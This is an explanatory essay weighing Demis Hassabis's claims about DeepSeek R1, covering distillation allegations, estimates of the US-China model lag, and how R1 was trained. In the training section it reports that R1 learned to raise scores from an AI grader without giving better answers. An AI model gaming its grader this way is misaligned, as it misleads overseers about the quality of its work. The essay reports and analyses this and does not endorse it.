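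DeepSeek says that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data (text generated by a model). But it found that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It also says that it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of the base model's training.

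So Hassabis's claim that DeepSeek had trained on Western models' outputs was correct if taken literally. But the admission does little to set R1 apart. Scientific American points out that most other large language models also learn from the web, and so take in any AI-generated text already there.

For the later training, DeepSeek says it took the first reasoning examples from its own R1-Zero. It kept only readable attempts with correct answers, which human annotators and language models, including V3, rewrote in a more natural style. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees who reviewed the paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

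These denials are limited in scope. The statements about the cooldown and the reasoning examples mention OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Google. The statement about web pages and e-books covers only the base model, but R1 also reused some of V3's later training examples for tasks other than reasoning. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can check the denials directly. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a published commentary that objects to the *Nature* article's "opaque training data disclosure".

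OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could have collected o1's final answers but not the long intermediate steps that R1 learned to write. Taboga notes that R1 was unusual at the time in showing its reasoning.

### What independent researchers concluded

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that DeepSeek's rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples. But based on the results of other laboratories' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method, he thought it probably worked well enough without those examples.

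One replication, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model and used simple rules to score the answers. As with R1-Zero, test scores and answer length both grew during training.

DeepSeek also tried to rule out the possibility that its method worked only because the base model had already seen o1's reasoning. It used reinforcement learning to train a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method can evidently improve reasoning without help from o1, although R1-Zero, which started from a much larger base model, reached 77.9%.

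This evidence shows that DeepSeek did not need to distil o1 to build a reasoning model, but it cannot rule out that DeepSeek did so.

The quality of the base model is harder to account for. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who also reviewed the paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that reinforcement learning needs a decent guesser to start from. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the model gets no reward and learns nothing from it. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. If the model has a probability p of getting a question right on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is

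1 − (1 − p)^16

At p = 10% this is about 81%, but at p = 1% it is only 15%. A base model that is somewhat better at guessing therefore gives reinforcement learning far more correct answers to reinforce. Science News adds that V3's base may have been good at guessing partly because of other models' outputs on the web. R1 could then have relied on Western models in an important way even if DeepSeek never set out to copy them, though the extent is unknown.

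The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Hassabis made. R1 drew on Western research and probably learned something from Western models' answers, but DeepSeek's account of how R1 learned to reason is plausible and fits the work of other laboratories.

### Anthropic's allegation of February 2026

A month after the Davos interview, Anthropic made a much more detailed allegation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting abilities from its Claude models to improve their own. It alleges that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use from China.

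| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are just under 1% of the total. Their importance depends on how they were used. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated with R1, over five times as many, to distill R1 into smaller models. But it needed only thousands of examples to start R1's own reasoning training, so a well-chosen set of 150,000 could make a real difference.

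Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using technical records and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. This is more than the January 2025 reports offered, but Anthropic published a summary, not the records. It also competes with all three companies and advocates tighter export controls. In the same post it argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as evidence that the controls have failed.

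The post does not mention R1 or date DeepSeek's activity, so DeepSeek could have used the exchanges for a later model. If the allegation is true, it makes earlier distillation a little more plausible, but it is not evidence of how DeepSeek made R1.

### The American government's claims about Kimi K3

In July 2026, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the US government made a similar accusation against the company. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged that it had targeted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". According to *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026), the government was investigating both this allegation and a claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on restricted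 Nvidia chips outside China.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts disputed the accusation within a day. They called it "political" and "reckless", complained that officials had not justified it, and pointed out that a model's outputs are not under copyright. The copyright point concerns whether distillation is legally theft, so Moonshot could still have distilled Claude even if it stole nothing.

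Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, objected that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs alone. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot added some of those outputs late in training, and it doesn't address Anthropic's February complaint about earlier Claude models. The 1 July date is also doubtful, since it may be when Anthropic restored access to Fable rather than when it first released the model.

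OpenAI was more cautious than the government. Its president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). In late October, Taboga still described the claims as "contested and unadjudicated", and wrote that Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on distilled data. K3 did best at the kinds of task that Anthropic says Moonshot had targeted. This may point to distillation, but every leading laboratory was working on coding and multi-step tasks by then.

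### What distillation would mean for the value of a lead

If R1 depended heavily on Western models' outputs, DeepSeek's team was less capable on its own than R1 made it appear, and people who saw R1 as proof of Chinese independence overreacted. But that dependence would have been bad news for investors in OpenAI or Google, because those companies' lead is worth less if rivals can copy it cheaply.

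Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion to develop a model and earns $100 million a month from it until a rival offers an equally good one. If the rival needs twelve months, the laboratory earns $1.2 billion, for a net gain of $200 million. If the rival can catch up in six months by copying, the laboratory earns only $600 million, for a net loss of $400 million.

The effect on chipmakers is less clear. Distillation needs a strong model to copy, so somebody still has to buy the chips to train one. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips. But if laboratories cannot earn back what they spend on frontier models, they may eventually spend less on them. Chip sales could then weaken for a different reason from the one that worried investors in January 2025, even if DeepSeek's cost figure is false.

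DeepSeek's own experiments show how well copying another model can work. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's mid-sized models by reinforcement learning alone, and it solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. A model of the same size that was trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that this second method, called distillation, is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

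Taboga doubts that copying works as well for long tasks, such as writing and testing a large program. A model that learns by imitation sees the situations its teacher gets into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it may be in a situation that the teacher never met, with no example of how to get back. If it has a small, independent chance ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, the chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is

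1 − (1 − ε)^T

A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has about a 10% chance of making at least one error in ten steps, and a 63% chance in a hundred. A model trained by reinforcement learning trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it can learn to recover from them. Imitation therefore transfers a teacher model's answers better than its ability to recover from errors. Taboga adds that laboratories can hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which removes the most useful material for an imitator but hardly affects ordinary customers.

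This argument suggests a lead is safe only from a rival that does nothing but imitate. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, so R1 could have learned to recover from errors even if some of its starting ability came from elsewhere. A rival can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's attempts, as Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing with Claude. The rival's model then learns from its own mistakes, which largely removes the problem Taboga describes.

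Taboga calls the durability of the American laboratories' advantage "an open empirical question". A distilled model may score close to the frontier on benchmarks even if it still fails at long tasks, and those scores are what investors see when a new model comes out.

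## How far Chinese models were behind

Hassabis did not say how he arrived at six months. Measuring a lag requires dated scores on the same test. If an American model first solves 80% of a set of problems in March and a Chinese model first does so in September, the lag is six months.

Press reports often give the difference between two scores on one day instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) cites a Stanford report in which Anthropic's top model was 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's.

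Such a percentage is hard to convert into months. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's V4 scored 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. V4 was only three percentage points behind, but it got four times as many problems wrong.

The conversion works better on a scale without an upper limit, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. If the leading score rises steadily, then

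lag ≈ difference in scores ÷ yearly rise in the leading score

Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. A six-month lag is therefore a gap of about 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one, so a company that stays six months behind falls further behind in ability as progress speeds up.

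### R1 measured against o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI dates the full o1 to 17 December, and R1 followed on 20 January 2025. On Epoch AI's index R1 scored 139.3, which lies between o1-mini at 136.6 and o1 at 142.7. (The R1 score comes from an earlier version of the index, but two models that appear in both versions moved by less than a point.) R1's lag depends on which of these models it matched:

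| R1 compared with | Date of the American model | R1's lag |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 130 days, or 4.3 months |
| A point between o1-mini and o1, in proportion to the scores | about 25 October 2024 | 87 days, or 2.9 months |
| The full o1 | 17 December 2024 | 34 days, or 1.1 months |

The index cannot settle the matter, because R1's margin of error overlaps with those of both o1-mini and o1.

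The estimated lag also depends on the benchmark. According to Taboga, R1 was "broadly at parity" with the full o1 in mathematics and science, so those subjects alone would suggest a lag of about a month. R1 was much weaker at solving software problems. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, R1 solved 25%. DeepSeek's V3.1, released seven months after R1, solved 55%.

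Release dates also hide how long a company had a model before the public did. The lag between finished models is

lag between releases + leader's wait before release − follower's wait before release

If both companies wait equally long to release a finished model, the gap between release dates equals the true lag. If the American company waits three months and the Chinese company waits two weeks, the true lag is two and a half months longer than that gap.

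OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1. It did not release o3 until 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI scored the April version about 7 points above R1. The o3 announcement does not change when OpenAI reached R1's level, but it means DeepSeek was further behind OpenAI's best work in January 2025 than a comparison with o1 suggests.

### Whether R1 was closer than people expected

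Epoch AI has also measured the lag between the two countries day by day. It takes the best Chinese score to date and calculates how long it has been since the leading American model was at that level or below, treating scores within one point as equal. It found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to late 2025 and ranged from four to 14. The four-month minimum fits the comparison of R1 with OpenAI's September models better than the one with the full o1.

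The 14-month maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, only eight months before R1. Ruth Porat's remark at Davos that Alphabet was "probably a year-plus ahead" was therefore an understandable estimate in January 2025, but R1 showed it was out of date. Others had believed the lead was much longer. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) refers to a time when China was up to five years behind.

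R1 was closer to the frontier than many Western observers had thought, even on the least favourable comparison in the table. Hassabis may not have been surprised, since he followed the Chinese laboratories professionally, but R1 was news to an investor whose knowledge of Chinese models dated from early 2024.

### Six months in January 2026

A year later, American models had pulled further ahead on Epoch AI's index. In data through mid-December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the best Chinese score, 145.3, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro led overall with 154.0. The 8.7-point gap is more than twice the one between R1 and o1, and at 14 points a year it amounts to about seven and a half months.

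Epoch AI's day-by-day method gives a longer lag. By the time of the Davos interview, o3 had been out for nine months, and no Chinese model in the data had matched it. The lag was therefore about nine months, unless a better Chinese model had appeared in the weeks between the end of the data and the interview.

The gap widened mostly in the second half of 2025. An Alibaba model from July scored 145.3, about 2 points behind the American leader at the time, and Chinese companies had barely improved on that score by December. But Epoch AI's estimates for individual models are rough. Its range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, so that model could have been anywhere from well behind o3 to almost level with Gemini 3 Pro.

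CAISI's nearest evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The American models in this comparison were then three months old (GPT-5) and five and a half months old (Anthropic's Opus 4):

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
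| GPQA (science) | 83.8% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 56.2% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 50.5% | 65.6% | 66.7% |

Kimi had surpassed GPT-5 in this mathematics test. In science it had surpassed Opus 4 but not GPT-5, and in programming and cybersecurity it had not reached Opus 4's level. It was therefore less than three months behind in the mathematics test and more than five and a half months behind in programming and cybersecurity.

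The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) cites outside data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones closed, so this lag is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the two countries.

The six-month estimate was about right, or if anything slightly too low. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that the "conventional wisdom" before July 2026 was a lag of six to eight months.

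### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's V4 is the clearest example of how much the estimated lag can depend on the choice of tests. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then two months old. But CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old.

CAISI used a method from exam research called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

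pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks. CAISI used it to fit 35 models on 16 benchmarks, gave equal weight to five fields, and rescaled the abilities so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

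| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

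V4 was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

V4 did almost as well as the American models on well-known public tests in mathematics and science. It fell far behind on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose questions are not public. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but can hardly tune it to unseen questions. V4's public scores may therefore overstate its general ability, although the private tests may also just be harder.

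CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has not been neutral. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The best American model led on almost all of that evaluation's 19 benchmarks, by the widest margins in programming and cybersecurity. For V4, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

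British testers also found a lag of months, though a shorter one. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), V4 did as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as an American model released five months earlier. It did worse on long simulated attacks, scoring below a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when new. Overall, the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

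### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came closer in July 2026, when it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. That put it third overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score was comparable to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead was gone, and that American leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead.

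The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used two methods to calculate K3's lag on both indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The first was to find the American models that score just above and just below K3 and count the time since each came out. The second was to fit a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines, which makes the result depend less on any one release.

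| Index | Lag from the nearest American models | Lag between trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 estimated a score of 155.5 from early results. The estimate could be off by two or three points.

The indexes differ partly because they test different things. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and includes harder mathematics. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability, which seems fair. A company choosing a model for routine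 programming might reasonably care about the 1.5-month gap, but a government worried about the most advanced abilities should pay more attention to the six-month gap.

K3's weaknesses are clearest in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to 28.5. The assessment also tested whether models could exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average.

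Several people who follow the field suspected that K3's scores overstated its abilities. Jack Clark, who co-founded Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, thought the model's brittleness suggested "benchmaxxing", meaning tuning a model to benchmarks at the expense of other abilities (*Import AI 465*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, called it a very good model but estimated that it was at least four months behind, with six as the best guess. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index also exactly matched the trend in earlier Chinese models, so it may have been a smaller advance than the headlines suggested.

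### Models that laboratories hold back

All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and it was more capable than any model the company then sold. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not make it generally available. Scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index at 161, well above K3's 155.5.

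Adding Mythos to the comparison doesn't change K3's lag, because American companies had passed K3's level before Mythos appeared. It does change the estimate of how long Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model. Scaling01 projected that they would match Mythos in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. China can therefore be five months behind and still need most of a year to catch up.

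The projection already looks too slow for cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported that by September 2026 a new open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. An unnamed American AI company had made the comparison. That puts the lag at five months, and the committees concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Five months is only slightly less than six, but the committees were alarmed because Anthropic had thought Mythos too dangerous for general release, while anyone could download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards.

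China Daily reported the smallest gap on record in October 2026, but Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The time and score gaps can differ because scores rise in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the score gap widens immediately, but the time lag grows by only one day.

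None of this evidence supports a lag of one or two years at any time since R1 or shows a Chinese model clearly in the lead overall. Hassabis's estimate of six months has held up well as a rough measure of the gap in general ability, though K3 is somewhat closer to the leading models on everyday tasks.

### What a six-month lag means for "overreaction"

People who concluded from R1 only that the American lead was much shorter than they had thought did not overreact. If an investor believed on 19 January 2025 that Chinese companies were 18 months behind, and learned a week later that one of them was at most four months behind, a large change of mind was the right response. Hassabis himself cited R1 as evidence that the lag was not one or two years, so by his own account many people had overestimated it and should have revised their estimates.

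But R1 was a poor basis for predicting that the United States would soon lose its lead, a possibility many people raised. It was strongest in mathematics and science, and DeepSeek released it a month after OpenAI had announced a stronger model. Every model that took the lead on Epoch AI's index between 2023 and December 2025 was American, and by the end of that period the gap in scores had grown. Extending the trend from GPT-4's 14-month lead to R1 would have put China ahead by the summer of 2025.

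The lag has even less to do with Nvidia's share price, because a developer that stays six months behind the frontier has to keep training larger models as the frontier advances, which takes chips.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how the leader uses the time. The British institute treats the lag as time for companies to repair their defences before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. It called this four-to-seven-month window "short".

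## Whether DeepSeek produced anything new

Hassabis's test for innovation beyond the frontier was whether a Chinese company could invent something like "a new transformer". According to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of his CNBC interview, he said inventing something is "about 100 times harder" than copying it. He almost certainly did not mean the number literally, but the claim explains how he could consider Chinese companies close behind and still unproven as innovators.

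The transformer is a very high standard, and a laboratory can do something new without reaching it. There are roughly three grades of novelty:

- A new paradigm changes what a whole field builds. The transformer did this, and the reasoning model arguably did too.
- A new method does a known job in a different way, such as a cheaper way to judge a model's attempts during training.
- Better engineering gets more out of known methods. DeepSeek did this when it kept its H800 chips calculating while data was in transit.

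### What the reaction presupposed

Investors did not need to believe in a new paradigm to sell Nvidia's shares, because a saving in computing power affects chip orders the same way whether it comes from a discovery or from careful programming. Known techniques may even be worse for a chipmaker, because other developers can adopt them sooner.

Hassabis's objection is a good answer to people who expected China to take the lead, because a country can't get ahead just by catching up. It also weakens the comparison with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, because R1 was not the first model of its kind.

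Hassabis said in Paris that R1 contained no scientific breakthrough, but he credited DeepSeek with "extremely good engineering", according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*. He also said that R1 "changes things on a geopolitical scale". That remark is hard to reconcile with his later view that the West had massively overreacted, unless he was thinking mainly of share prices.

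### The R1-Zero experiment

Developers usually teach a base model to reason by first showing it worked examples written by people. DeepSeek skipped this stage when it trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that came before R1. Its researchers suspected that human examples would limit the model, partly because people tend to leave their checks and false starts out of written solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the training as a loop:

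1. DeepSeek gave the base model a question and a short instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
2. The model wrote 16 separate responses.
3. A program scored each response. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems it ran the code on test cases. Responses also earned a reward for keeping to the required format.
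4. The training algorithm made the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million responses. The researchers did not use a second AI model to grade the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit such a grader's weaknesses. They also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

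R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer out of 16 attempts, the score was 86.7%. (Mercer and colleagues, who wrote in February 2025, give 71.0% for a single attempt, where the revised paper has 77.9%.)

The model also began to write longer responses, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. It checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". After 8,200 steps the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both the scores and the typical length jumped.

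This was less spontaneous than it might seem. DeepSeek says it had already trained the base model on a great deal of mathematics and code that contained worked reasoning. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to ten base models and found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which most replicators used, could already reflect on their own answers before this training. In those models at least, reinforcement learning strengthened a behaviour they already showed.

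### How R1-Zero became R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. DeepSeek made R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chosen examples, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, explains. Each stage changed the scores:

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers the answers) |
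|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Base model after fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 mixed examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After a final round of reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The model at the second stage wrote more readably than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower in mathematics, and two further stages closed the gap. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping a higher share of the words in its reasoning in a single language. This lowered its scores slightly, but the researchers kept the reward because people found the result easier to read.

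For requests with no single correct answer, DeepSeek used AI graders, including one trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse replies. It used these graders only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 training steps. When they were used for more steps, the model learned to get higher scores from the grader without giving better answers.

R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, so the R1-Zero experiment had already produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics. The later training stages made the model useful to ordinary people. R1-Zero alone might have impressed researchers, but it would hardly have taken DeepSeek's app to the top of the App Store.

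DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one with 7 billion parameters, about 1% of R1's size, solved 55.5% of the AIME problems. OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 44.6% four months earlier. DeepSeek needed no new method to make the small models, but anyone with a good home computer could now run a model that beat o1-preview on this test.

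### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek used its own algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for the fourth step of the loop. It had introduced GRPO eleven months before R1 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a small mathematics model.

An algorithm of this kind has to determine whether a response was better than expected, so that it reinforces a correct answer strongly when the model nearly always gets the question wrong and only slightly when the question is easy. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the expectation from a value model, a second network that is usually about as large as the first and learns to predict the final reward from a partly written response. With a base model of 671 billion parameters, a second network of similar size requires a great deal of extra memory and computation.

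GRPO replaces the prediction with a measurement. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of response i, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for that response, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the advantages are

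- correct response: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73
- each wrong response: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the correct response more likely and the three wrong ones less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct response would have had an advantage of only 0.58. A correct response therefore counts three times as much when it is the only one of the four, and no second model is needed to estimate how hard the question was.

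The value model's predictions are also particularly difficult to get right when responses are long. A reasoning model may write a page that contains a mistake and then start again, so the first page is a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right. GRPO avoids the need for these predictions by using the reward for the final answer.

The rest of GRPO is older. Like PPO, it limits how much one update can change the model's behaviour, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version. In the 2024 paper, GRPO raised the small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. That training used a learned grader and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from a much stronger base model, replaced the grader with simple checks and allowed responses up to 64 times as long.

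GRPO was probably not essential to the result. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did much worse at a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. Hu and colleagues used plain PPO on the mid-sized Alibaba model that DeepSeek had also trained by reinforcement learning alone, and got better scores than DeepSeek in a tenth of the training steps. GRPO is a real invention of moderate importance. It makes training cheaper and simpler, but other algorithms can also teach a model to reason.

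### What OpenAI had done first

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, September 2024) reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI said o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first did not work. Four months later, DeepSeek described much the same behaviour in R1-Zero. OpenAI reported an AIME score of 74.4% for o1, within a few points of R1-Zero's.

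The post gives no algorithm, training data or rule for rewards, and OpenAI cites "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek could not have copied the method from the post. But anyone who read it learned that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, which helps a laboratory decide how to use its computing power.

Moonshot AI also seems to have drawn that lesson. Mercer and colleagues note that it released Kimi k1.5, another model trained with reinforcement learning, on the same day DeepSeek released R1, and reported an AIME score of 77.5%. Since two Chinese companies published similar results on the same day, any strong laboratory could probably have arrived at the idea by then.

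Much of the rest was also known. Mercer and colleagues trace the mixture-of-experts design of V3 back to Google's GShard, a translation model from 2020. They attribute DeepSeek's results to "clever engineering" that built on published research. They also mention researchers who tried similar training two years earlier and got far worse results, presumably because their base models were weaker.

Subbarao Kambhampati's point that reinforcement learning needs a decent guesser to start from also suggests that much of the credit belongs to the base model. According to Science News, V3's base model was already more accurate on reasoning problems than OpenAI's GPT-4o. On this view, reinforcement learning brought out abilities that the model had gained in earlier training.

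All this supports Hassabis's claim that DeepSeek used known techniques, but DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to combine them, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how o1's training worked. It is impossible to say whether R1-Zero was the first model to learn such reasoning without worked examples, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 was trained on any.

### Replications and corrections

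DeepSeek published its method, so other researchers could use it. Scientific American reported that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's training the "de facto" reference for reinforcement learning on reasoning. It also calls the model "fully open-source", which overstates its openness, since researchers replicating R1 had to supply their own training data and many of the settings.

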